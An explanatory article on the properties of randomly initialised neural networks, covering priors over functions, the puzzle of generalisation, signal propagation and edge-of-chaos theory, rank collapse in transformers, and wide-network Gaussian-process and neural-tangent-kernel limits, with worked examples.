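# Properties of randomly initialised neural networks and their relevance to learning theory

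## What is a randomly initialised network, and what is claimed for it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph. Training traditionally starts from random weights. A randomly initialised network, or untrained network for short, is one whose weights come from a chosen probability distribution and have not yet been changed by any data.

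An untrained network has regular, measurable properties even though it cannot identify anything, and researchers use these properties in quite different ways. Some use the untrained network as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. Others think the random state already explains much of why trained networks work as well as they do, and a few neuroscientists use randomly wired networks to model brain activity.

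### A network small enough to compute by hand

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. A popular activation is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without activations, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer without an activation. Each number in a layer's output is the output of one unit, or neuron. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

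A two-layer network with a single output has the formula

f(x) = v · ReLU(Wx + b) + c

where v is the list of weights leading from the hidden units to the output, and c is one more bias. Take two inputs and three hidden units, leave the biases at zero, and suppose that a random draw gives the weights below. For the input x = (1, 2) the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
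|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, −1.2 | −1.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.4, 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The output is 0.4. For the input (2, 1), only the second unit stays above zero, and the output is −0.95. If a positive output means "yes" and a negative one "no", this network already sorts its inputs into two classes, although the sorting is arbitrary.

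Training uses a loss function, which measures how wrong the output is, for instance ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the correct answer. Gradient descent moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss: new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where η is the learning rate. If the correct answer for (1, 2) is 1, a single step with η = 0.1 moves the output from 0.4 to about 1.02. The first hidden unit's weights don't change in this step, because ReLU has set its output to zero and their gradient is zero. In practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. They then measure generalisation, which is the network's performance on test data, the examples they kept out of training.

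### Why the weights start random

Suppose that the three hidden units had all started with the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weight. The gradient for the incoming weights of unit i is

(f(x) − y) · vᵢ · ReLU′(wᵢ · x) · x

where wᵢ stands for its incoming weights, vᵢ for its outgoing weight, and ReLU′ for the slope of ReLU (1 above zero, 0 below). Two units with equal w and equal v get equal gradients, so they stay identical after every step, and a network of three units can never do more than a network of one. Starting every weight at zero is worse still. The zero in v wipes out the gradient for W, the zero outputs of the hidden units wipe out the gradient for v, and no weight moves at all. Random draws from a continuous distribution break the tie, since two units then almost never start out equal.

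Each setting of a network's weights determines one function, and this mapping is called the parameter-function map. A probability distribution over weights therefore gives a probability distribution over functions. The explainer *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* uses P(f) for the probability that a network computes the function f immediately after random initialisation. This P(f) is the network's prior over functions, in the Bayesian sense of what one would expect before seeing any data.

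This prior need not be even, even when each weight is as likely to be positive as negative. The smallest possible example is f(x) = v · ReLU(wx), where v and w are single numbers drawn in this way. If the inputs are −1 and +1, and any output above zero counts as "yes" and anything else as "no", there are four conceivable labellings. Half of all draws produce "no, no", a quarter produce "yes, no", a quarter produce "no, yes", and none produce "yes, yes".

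The unevenness also depends on the distribution of the initial weights. Neylon (2022), in *A Visual Exploration of Random Neural Networks*, draws untrained networks as pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates as input and outputs its colour. In a network of 27 layers with 30 units each, widening the range of the weights from ±0.5 to ±1 gradually adds fine detail to the picture.

### The puzzle: networks that can memorise anything still generalise

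This matters because theorists do not know why trained networks generalise. The classical answer comes from statistical learning theory, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains for philosophers. The theory compares the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong with its true risk, which is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. It guarantees a small gap between the two if the learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class of functions. A class too limited to fit arbitrary labels cannot fit the training data well by accident, so a good fit is evidence that the classifier will also do well on fresh examples.

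Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image networks are limited in this sense. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, replaced the training labels with random ones, and trained the same networks with the same settings. This left no pattern linking pictures to labels for the networks to learn. The figures below are percentage accuracies without data augmentation or weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a plain layered network like the one worked out above.

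| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

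The networks memorised the noise almost perfectly but scored about 10% on the test images, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network also reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, without its settings being retuned for the task. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights that can produce any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each. For 50,000 photographs of 3,072 numbers each, it needs 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

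So the networks are not limited in the way the classical guarantee requires. The two standard aids explain little of their accuracy, since using both raised Inception's score on true labels by only about three points, to 89.05%. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that bounds of the classical type cannot explain the networks' performance when the data are noisy. If even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of fresh examples, then a network with no training errors has a gap of at least q between its training error and its error on fresh examples, however many examples it trained on.

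The classical theory is still mathematically correct, but it offers no guarantee for these networks, which do well anyway. Most of the enormous number of functions that fit the training data perfectly would be useless on new examples, yet training finds a useful one. Theorists use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a learner to one function rather than another when both fit the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that it is still unclear how training selects a good function from so large a class.

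### Where the selection could come from

One possible explanation for why trained networks generalise is the architecture together with the initialisation. Random weights may already make useful functions more likely, and training may mostly preserve that bias. Another possible explanation is the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues point out that SGD on a linear model always settles on a solution with small weights, even though the loss does not penalise large ones, and something similar may happen in deep networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, doubt that this is the main explanation, because earlier experiments found networks that generalise using methods without gradients.

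The last candidate is the data. The random-label experiment is evidence for this, because Inception's test accuracy fell from 85.75% to 9.78% when only the labels changed, with the same architecture and optimiser. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that patterns in the training data shape a model's internal structure, which in turn shapes how the model generalises.

The candidates do not exclude one another. A preference for certain functions helps only if real data come from such functions, so any complete account has to include the data. The dispute is over how much each candidate contributes to which function is selected. Studying an untrained network helps isolate one candidate, because neither an optimiser nor data has changed the network.

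Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network by finding the parts inside it that produce its behaviour: features (internal variables that stand for something, such as an edge or a topic), circuits that combine them, and the algorithms that these circuits carry out. It is usually about what a particular network has learned, whereas random-network theory is about what a network of that type was disposed to do before training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter definition, under which an explanation must concern the model itself, describe its real causal mechanism, and be open to refutation. Simon and colleagues report a recent split in the field between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions. They compare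 mechanistic interpretability to biology and the mathematical theory of training to physics.

### Three claims about untrained networks

People who say untrained networks matter may be making any of three claims, and evidence for the weakest gives little support to the strongest.

**The baseline claim** is that anyone who credits training with a property of a network should check that the property was absent before training. Truzzi and Cusack, in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled*, a paper on untrained networks, argue for measuring the effect of training directly because a network's responses depend on its architecture as well as on what it learned. In *Reason to Play* (2026), a study of how well language models predict the brain activity of people playing video games, trained models beat random copies of the same architecture by a factor of 6.4 to 6.9. The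 comparison was less clear in *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which measured the size of certain structures built from groups of neurons. In one architecture, five of twelve untrained structures were larger than their trained counterparts, so size alone is poor evidence of learning there. The baseline claim is hard to dispute, but researchers do not always act on it. *Reason to Play* notes that an earlier analysis of the same brain data included no random controls.

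**The prior claim** is that P(f), the prior over functions, explains much of generalisation. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, compares the functions that SGD finds with those obtained by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. It concludes that a strong bias in the parameter-function map, "rather than a special property of SGD", is the primary explanation for generalisation, and that the optimiser is responsible for second-order differences. *Why neural networks generalise*, a review of this line of research, rates it as the most important work of its time on understanding neural networks. Teney and colleagues also look for the source of generalisation in random-weight networks, but add that the helpful bias comes from particular components, such as ReLU, and that other architectures lack it.

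The claim usually comes with one or both of two more specific ideas. Simplicity bias is the idea that the prior gives more probability to simple functions. The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise poorly. *Deep lifts* (2026) is among the latest theoretical work on networks drawn at random from the settings that fit.

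Two objections apply to the prior claim as a whole. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling the preferred functions simple explains less than it seems to. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation, since the classical theorems concern the size of a class of functions. The explanation also has to assume that the patterns worth learning in the world are simple in the relevant sense, which may well be true but needs its own argument.

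The other objection is empirical. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image networks from starting weights of many different scales. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, every run fitted more than 99.5% of the training data, yet test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6% depending on the starting scale. With a well-tuned training recipe, accuracy was 94.2% regardless of the starting scale. The recipe that works best in practice therefore removes at least one effect of the random start. However, Das and colleagues varied only the scale, so the architecture could still impose a preference at every scale.

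**The centrality claim** is that the properties of untrained networks should be central to understanding both artificial and biological learning. Its strongest form, that untrained networks should be the main object of study and trained ones secondary, appears to have no defender in print, though several authors hold something close to it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is there in the neural network before learning happens?*, argues that a learner with no prior structure could only memorise, and that a network therefore has a characteristic way of learning before it sees any data. The premise is sound, but it shows only that some prior structure must exist, not how much of what a network finally learns is due to that structure.

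The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has a more practical motive. It studies random networks as a first step towards understanding trained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running the network, and likens random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. ARC acknowledges that the method relies on the weights being random and will have no practical use until it handles trained networks.

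In neuroscience, Sederberg and Nemenman, in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, investigate random wiring as an alternative to the view that selective neurons belong to specially organised pools. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, use a random network as a minimal model of recorded brain activity and call for stronger tests. An appendix to *Double-Scoring* (2026) makes the most speculative proposal. It argues that a horse's genome is far too small to specify trillions of neural connections, so evolution may have selected rules for random wiring that tend to produce useful circuits, such as those for walking, before any learning. If so, the distribution behind the wiring is the result of a long search and has little in common with the standard distributions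 that engineers use.

The ordinary view of training conflicts with the centrality claim. *You Are What You Eat* expresses this view when it describes models as initially unorganised and gaining structure during training. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a little evidence for it. The paper looked for orderly geometric relations between the weights of networks trained on related tasks. Networks that shared a random starting point mostly showed much less of this order than networks whose shared starting point came from earlier training on many tasks.

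## What do random layers do to the geometry of their inputs?

A photograph described by d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and each layer of a network moves that point. If a layer moves two photographs to the same place, no later layer can separate them. When the weights are random, researchers can calculate in advance how far apart two inputs will end up, which helps predict which networks are trainable.

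### Random directions in many dimensions

The cosine of the angle between two vectors (lists of numbers) is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the d entries of each vector are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero, the vectors' dot product is a sum of d terms, each as likely to be negative as positive. The terms mostly cancel, so the sum grows like √d, while the product of the two lengths grows like d. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.01 for d = 10,000. At d = 10,000, the angle is usually within a degree of 90°, and fewer than one in a million pairs of vectors have a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05.

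This is an example of concentration: an average of many independent random terms tends to stay close to its expected value. Lengths concentrate as well, so a random matrix roughly preserves distances. Let A be a matrix with k rows whose entries are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1/k. On average the squared length of Ax equals the squared length of x, with a typical relative error of √(2/k). Since A(x − y) = Ax − Ay, the same holds for the squared distance between two points. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, extends this to many points at once. For any n points and any error ε between 0 and 1, there is a matrix A with a number of rows proportional to ln(n)/ε² such that every pair of points satisfies

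(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Ax − Ay‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

and a random A will do with high probability. For 10,000 photographs and ε = 0.2, 3,000 rows bring the chance of failure below one in a thousand, however many pixels the photographs have.

The lemma applies to a finite set of points chosen before the matrix. It can't cover every possible input, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns always sends some directions to zero. A random projection preserves the arrangement of the points without improving it, so it will not make it easier to separate two classes that overlap in a complicated way. The lemma also covers only matrices, whereas a network applies an activation after each one.

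### Keeping the signal the same size

The first thing to check is whether the signal survives at all. Take a layer with n inputs y₁, …, yₙ and independent weights of mean zero and variance s/n, and leave the biases at zero. Each unit computes z = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ. The variance of z is s times the average of the squared inputs. Since z is as likely to be negative as positive, and ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, the average of ReLU(z)² is half the variance of z. One layer therefore changes the variance by a fixed factor:

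variance in the next layer = (s/2) × variance in this layer

With s = 1, the variance halves at every layer, so about 10⁻¹⁵ of it remains after 50 layers. With s = 4, it doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over the same depth. Only s = 2 keeps it constant. Setting the weight variance to 2/n is called He initialisation, after Kaiming He, who proposed it with colleagues in 2015.

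An older rule by Glorot and Bengio (2010) sets the weight variance to 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the widths of the layers on either side. It is a compromise between keeping signals steady in the forward pass and keeping gradients steady in the backward pass, and it suits activations that are nearly linear around zero. Between layers of equal width it gives 1/n, the value at which ReLU halves the signal variance at each layer. For ReLU networks in which random noise multiplies the signal, *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) gives the critical weight variance as 2/(μ₂n), where μ₂ is the mean square of the noise.

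He initialisation keeps the variance constant only on average over many random draws of the weights. In a network 1,000 units wide, the mean square of the signal typically shifts by about 7% at each layer and by about 50% over 50 layers. The total shift is typically larger in deeper or narrower networks.

### What ReLU does to angles

Random layers can make different inputs more similar even when the signal size stays stable. If two inputs have equal length and are at right angles, a unit's responses to them in a wide random layer are two independent Gaussian numbers before the activation. ReLU sets negative responses to zero, so the two lists of responses are no longer at right angles. With unit variance, the mean of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), so the average product of the two responses is 1/(2π), while the average square is 1/2. The ratio of these averages is the new cosine, 1/π or about 0.32,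 so the angle shrinks from 90° to about 71°.

For a general angle θ, in radians, the new angle θ′ satisfies

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

Cho and Saul derived this formula in 2009, and Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, use it in their theory of much larger architectures. Applying it repeatedly gives the following values for wide layers without biases. The last column is the squared distance between the two representations, divided by the squared length of either one.

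| Layers | Angle | Cosine | Relative squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 71° | 0.32 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 43° | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 29° | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 18° | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 9° | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The weight variance does not appear in the formula, because scaling the input of ReLU by a positive number only scales its output. He initialisation therefore stops the signal from fading but does not stop the angles between inputs from shrinking. After 50 layers, almost all of the representation is common to all inputs, and only the remaining 2% distinguishes a cat from a lorry. The information that distinguishes inputs may still be there in principle, but the untrained network gives nearly the same output for every input, and a weight change that raises the output for the cat also raises it for the lorry.

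Random layers can shrink the angles between inputs and still make the remaining differences easier to use for telling classes apart. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, proved that two random ReLU layers with sufficiently spread-out random biases can, with high probability, make any two classes linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides them. The classes can be badly tangled at first, as long as some minimum distance separates them. The required width is fairly modest for the first layer, but the bound for the second grows exponentially with a measure of the data's geometric complexity. That measure can be far smaller than the number of pixels if the data lie on a simple surface.

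### Order, chaos and how far information travels

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) develops the corresponding theory for other activations and includes biases. The weights have variance σ_w²/n and the biases σ_b². The theory uses a mean-field approximation, which treats the numbers entering a layer's units as Gaussian and is exact only for infinitely wide layers. The main example is tanh, an S-shaped activation with outputs between −1 and 1. In a tanh network, the length of the signal settles to a fixed value, often within four layers, whereas the similarity between the signals from two inputs takes about 20 layers to settle.

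What happens to the similarity depends on a single number, the stretch factor

χ = σ_w² × average of φ′(z)²

where φ′ is the slope of the activation and z is a Gaussian number with the settled variance. On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference between two inputs by χ. If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime, and any two inputs converge on the same representation. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic regime, where even near-duplicates drift apart until their similarity reaches a fixed value below 1. For tanh without biases the boundary is at σ_w = 1.

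Both the ordered and chaotic regimes lose information. Chaos keeps inputs apart, but deep in a chaotic network every pair of inputs has the same similarity, so two photographs of the same cat are as unlike as photographs of a cat and a lorry. Poole and colleagues illustrated the regimes by sending a circle of inputs through random networks. In the ordered regime the circle shrank towards a point, and in the chaotic regime it became a tangled curve whose length grew exponentially with depth, so the output was a complicated function of the position on the circle. In a network with one hidden layer, the length of the curve can grow no faster than the square root of the width (after the same correction for layer size), whatever the weights.

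*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) examines how many layers information passes through before it disappears. It shows that the gap between the similarity after ℓ layers and its final value shrinks roughly as e^(−ℓ/ξ), where the two variances and the activation determine the depth scale ξ. In the ordered regime, ξ = −1/ln χ. The depth scale is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 100 at χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at χ = 1, often called the edge of chaos.

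χ also controls the size of the gradients used in training. The theory predicts that each layer multiplies their mean square by χ as they travel backwards through the network. Over 100 layers, χ = 0.9 reduces it to about 0.00003 of its starting value and χ = 1.1 multiplies it by almost 14,000. Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks of 240 layers with 300 units each and found exponential decay when χ was below 1 and exponential growth when it was above 1.

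Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with weight variances between 1 and 4, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Networks trained successfully if their depth was at most about 6ξ. The pattern looked much the same for both datasets, for two optimisers, and for short and long training. This is strong evidence, because ξ comes from a calculation about untrained networks. However, they read the factor of six off their plots and could not explain it.

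Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, provided a further test. With dropout, two copies of the same input pass through different random subsets of units and drift apart, so no choice of variances makes the depth scale infinite. Switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, in line with the prediction.

Later work has kept the criterion but qualified it. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that starting at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability. *Opening the Black Box* (2024) notes that the first calculations located the edge only for infinite width. The original theory also excluded ReLU, for which the signal length has no stable value in general. The stretch factor for ReLU is still easy to compute. It is s/2, so He initialisation is exactly at the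 edge of chaos. The angles in the table therefore close slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, rather than exponentially.

A stretch factor of 1 is an average over directions, so a network can have this average and still stretch a few directions enormously and flatten many others. Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that the whole network stretches small changes by a factor close to 1 in every direction. Networks with independent Gaussian weights move further from this condition as they get deeper, because each layer adds its own distortion. Orthogonal weight matrices add none, because they only rotate and reflect, and a suitable activation such as tanh can stay close enough to linear to preserve the property. In 2018 Xiao and colleagues used this approach to train plain convolutional networks, a type used for images, with 10,000 layers.

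### Why attention makes tokens alike

A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector. The relevant similarity here is between tokens of the same text rather than between two separate inputs. Random token vectors are nearly perpendicular at first, for the reason given at the start. Each attention layer then mixes them by replacing each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed versions of all the tokens' vectors. The weights depend on scores that compare one token's "query" with another's "key", both of which are random linear functions of the token vectors at initialisation. If the parameters of these functions are small, all scores are close to zero, so every token gets about the same weight and every token receives about the same average, which is called rank collapse.

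Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast token vectors can converge in a network made only of attention layers. They measured how far the vectors are from all being identical. In suitable units, each layer reduces this distance to its cube or less, so a distance of 0.5 becomes at most 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001. The proof requires a small enough starting distance, but in their experiments the vectors also converged from well outside that range.

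Real transformers avoid this mainly through skip connections (or residual connections), which add a layer's input to its output. The effect is easy to calculate from Giorlandino and Goldt's equations. Let ρ be the typical cosine between two tokens of unit length in a long text, and α the strength of the skip connection. Suppose that attention is uniform and that the value weights, which transform the vectors before averaging, have unit scale. Every token then receives the same average, which has squared length ρ. After one attention layer, a token's squared length is α² + ρ, and the dot product of two tokens is α²ρ + ρ. The layer therefore multiplies the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) by 1 + 1/α².

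With α = 1 the ratio doubles at each layer, and a cosine of 0.01 grows to 0.91 in ten layers. With α = 3 the cosine is only 0.03 after ten layers but reaches 0.85 after 60. Deeper networks therefore need stronger skip connections to keep inputs distinct. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), which describes tokens becoming almost identical after 12 layers at initialisation, proposes multiplying the output of each block by 1/√N in a network of N layers. In the simplified calculation, the ratio then grows by a total factor of (1 + 1/N)ᴺ, which stays below 2.72 at any depth.

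*Transformers Get Stable* offers dropout as an alternative because it keeps the cosine between tokens below 1. However, the cosine alone is a poor test of success, because the differences that dropout creates are partly noise. In experiments by Schoenholz and colleagues, dropout also reduced how far information could travel through a network's layers.

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a fixed length. Dong and colleagues conclude that it does nothing to counter rank collapse, because rescaling vectors that already point the same way cannot separate them. With skip connections, however, its position affects how quickly the vectors collapse. Post-norm applies it after the addition, which shrinks the accumulated signal back to unit length each time, so every new attention layer counts as much as all the earlier ones together. Pre-norm applies it only to the input of the attention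 layer, so the accumulated signal keeps its length and each new layer changes its direction less. After 60 layers in the simplified calculation with α = 1, the value of 1 − ρ is about 10⁻¹⁶ for post-norm and about 0.02 for pre-norm. The full theory of Giorlandino and Goldt, which includes the small two-layer networks between the attention layers, also predicts a much later collapse for pre-norm.

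Larger query and key weights make attention less uniform, but Giorlandino and Goldt found that above a critical scale they cause a different failure, called entropy collapse. Each token attends to only a few others, and the random draw determines which ones. Skip connections do not prevent this, so the workable region combines small query and key weights with strong skip connections. Giorlandino and Goldt tested the prediction on a 60-layer transformer, with two starting points from each of the three regions, and the models that started in either kind of collapse failed to train. Six starting points are not many, but the theory also matched the measured similarity between tokens layer by layer.

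In the workable region, the theory also predicts that the gradients for the query and key weights vanish at initialisation for very long texts, so it is not obvious how attention starts to learn. Giorlandino and Goldt argue that the token vectors still receive gradients through the skip connections, so the first update changes those vectors and breaks the symmetry that the prediction relies on.

Most earlier proofs of clustering assumed that every layer has the same weights, and applying one map repeatedly often drives points together. In *Homogenized Transformers*, Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) showed that tokens can still cluster when every layer and every attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel) has its own independent random weights, as at a real initialisation. How strongly they cluster depends on the dimension of the vectors, the length of the text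 and how sharply attention focuses.

Rank collapse can also badly damage a network that has already learned something. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, trained small language models of 9 to 11 million weights normally for 1,500 steps, then gradually reduced the skip connections to 2% of their strength. The tokens collapsed, and the loss rose almost to that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the gradient on the query and key weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. Adding loss terms that reward diverse tokens did not help. Restoring the skip connections raised the query and key gradients by a factor of about ten million or more before any weight had changed. After the skip connections gradually returned to full strength, all 18 networks recovered their token diversity.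 They all still ended with a higher loss than their healthy counterparts, although lost training time may explain part of the gap.

### The same verdict for any dataset

These calculations predict whether a network can be trained, but not how well it will generalise. The depth scale of Schoenholz and colleagues depends only on the activation and the two variances, not on the data. Their successful networks fitted the training data perfectly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but correctly classified 98% of new MNIST digits and only 55% of new CIFAR-10 photographs. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues is a clearer case, because a criterion that depends only on the starting weights gives the same prediction for a network that will generalise as for one that will only memorise.

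Simon and colleagues describe the emerging theory of deep learning as mainly concerned with coarse aggregate statistics and average-case predictions. Signal propagation fits that description well because it tracks a typical length and a typical angle at each layer, and networks that compute entirely different functions can share both values. Poole and colleagues suggest also using such averages after training, as a null model for identifying which geometric properties of a trained network are unusual enough to need an explanation.

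## What do very wide random networks reveal about training?

If theorists let the width of every layer grow without limit, they can write down the probability distribution over the functions that the untrained network computes and, under certain conditions, the function that training will produce. Those conditions exclude much of what makes deep learning work, and finding out why led to rules that engineers now use to scale up networks.

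### Why the output becomes Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and write its output as

f(x) = (1/√n) · [v₁φ(w₁ · x) + … + vₙφ(wₙ · x)]

where φ is the activation and all the weights are independent draws with mean zero and a variance that does not depend on n. At the start, dividing by √n has the same effect as giving the outgoing weights a variance proportional to 1/n. Each hidden unit adds an independent random number with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem the output approaches a Gaussian number as n grows. The outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian for the same reason. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, as here, the covariance K(x, x′) between the outputs at each pair of inputs determines it completely.

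Neal proved this for one hidden layer in 1996, and Lee and colleagues extended it to deep networks in 2018. In a deep network, the units in a layer are not quite independent, because they all take input from the same previous layer. This dependence comes only from averages over the previous layer's units. In the limit of infinitely many units, those averages no longer vary from one random initialisation to the next, so the dependence disappears.

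The covariance can be worked out layer by layer. With weight variance σ_w²/n, bias variance σ_b² and inputs of d numbers, the recursion is

K₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d

K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² × average of φ(u)φ(u′)

where u and u′ are Gaussian numbers with mean zero, variances K_ℓ(x, x) and K_ℓ(x′, x′), and covariance K_ℓ(x, x′). In words, draw the two signals that a unit would receive from the two inputs, apply the activation to both, and average their product over all such draws.

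For ReLU networks without biases, this is the angle formula for random layers in another form. When the outputs are scaled to variance 1, the cosines from that formula are the correlations between outputs. If the first of two perpendicular inputs gives an output of 1, the expected output for the second is therefore 0.32 with one hidden layer and 0.87 with ten. Given a whole training set, the expected output at a new input x is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, where y lists the correct outputs, K holds the covariances between the network's outputs at the training inputs, and k(x) holds the covariances between its output at x and its output at each training input. This is the average prediction of all infinitely wide random networks that happen to fit the data, and computing it involves no training.

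### The neural tangent kernel

Engineers do not train networks by drawing them at random until one fits. To follow gradient descent instead, put all the weights in one list θ, with starting values θ₀, and keep only the first-order term in the change of weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. One gradient step on a single example (x′, y′) with the loss ½(f(x′) − y′)² changes the weights by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′). Substituting this into the approximation gives the change in the output at any other input x:

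change in f(x) = −η · K(x, x′) · (f(x′) − y′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Jacot and colleagues introduced K in 2018 and called it the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x.

The kernel approximation can be checked on the small three-unit network introduced at the start of this subject. The kernel of the input (1, 2) with itself is 10.26, counting the weights but not the biases. The training step described there, with an error of −0.6 and η = 0.1, should raise the output from 0.4 by 0.1 × 0.6 × 10.26, to 1.02, and it does. The kernel between (1, 2) and (2, 1) is 3.66, so the same step should move the output at (2, 1) from −0.95 to −0.73. The actual new value is −0.55, because the step switches on the third hidden unit, which was off for (2, 1), and a linear approximation doesn't account for that change.

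### Why width keeps the approximation accurate

In a wide network, each weight needs to move so little that few hidden units switch on or off. At the start, the n hidden units' contributions to the output have random signs, so their sum is about √n, and the factor 1/√n makes the output about 1. Training moves each outgoing weight in the helpful direction, so if each moves by δ, the changes add up to about nδ and the output changes by about nδ/√n = √n δ. Changing the output by 1 takes a δ of about 1/√n, which is 1% of a typical weight at n = 10,000. The incoming weights also move, shifting each hidden unit's signal by about 1%.

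The derivatives in ∇f then hardly change either, so the kernel keeps its starting value throughout training. In the limit, it does not even depend on the random draw. For one hidden layer with outgoing weights of variance 1, it is

K(x, x′) = average of φ(u)φ(u′) + (x · x′) × average of φ′(u)φ′(u′)

where the first term comes from the outgoing weights and the second from the incoming ones. Training becomes linear regression with ∇f(x; θ₀) as the list of features. If the network's starting output is zero, long training with small steps ends at k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, the same formula as for the Gaussian process but with the tangent kernel in place of the covariance.

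The kernel makes the network's inductive bias precise. The eigenvectors of the training set's kernel matrix are patterns of outputs across the examples. The error along each eigenvector shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so gradient descent fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first. Simon and colleagues describe how this analysis connects the architecture to the functions it favours, and how theorists use the analysis to predict the test error of linearised networks on a given target.

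### Every random network is close to a solution

The same smallness has a geometric explanation, which Amari (2020), in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood of Any Sufficiently Wide Random Network*, presents as a simple substitute for much harder proofs. Keep the incoming weights fixed, absorb the factor 1/√n into the outgoing weights v, and suppose that there are m training examples. The outputs on those examples are Xv, where X is an m × n table of hidden-unit outputs. If e lists the errors of the random starting network, the smallest correction to v that removes them all is

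Δv = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹e

Each entry of XXᵀ is a sum over n units and grows like n, so the inverse of the matrix shrinks like 1/n. Each individual correction is then of order 1/n, and the whole correction has length of order 1/√n, while v has length about 1.

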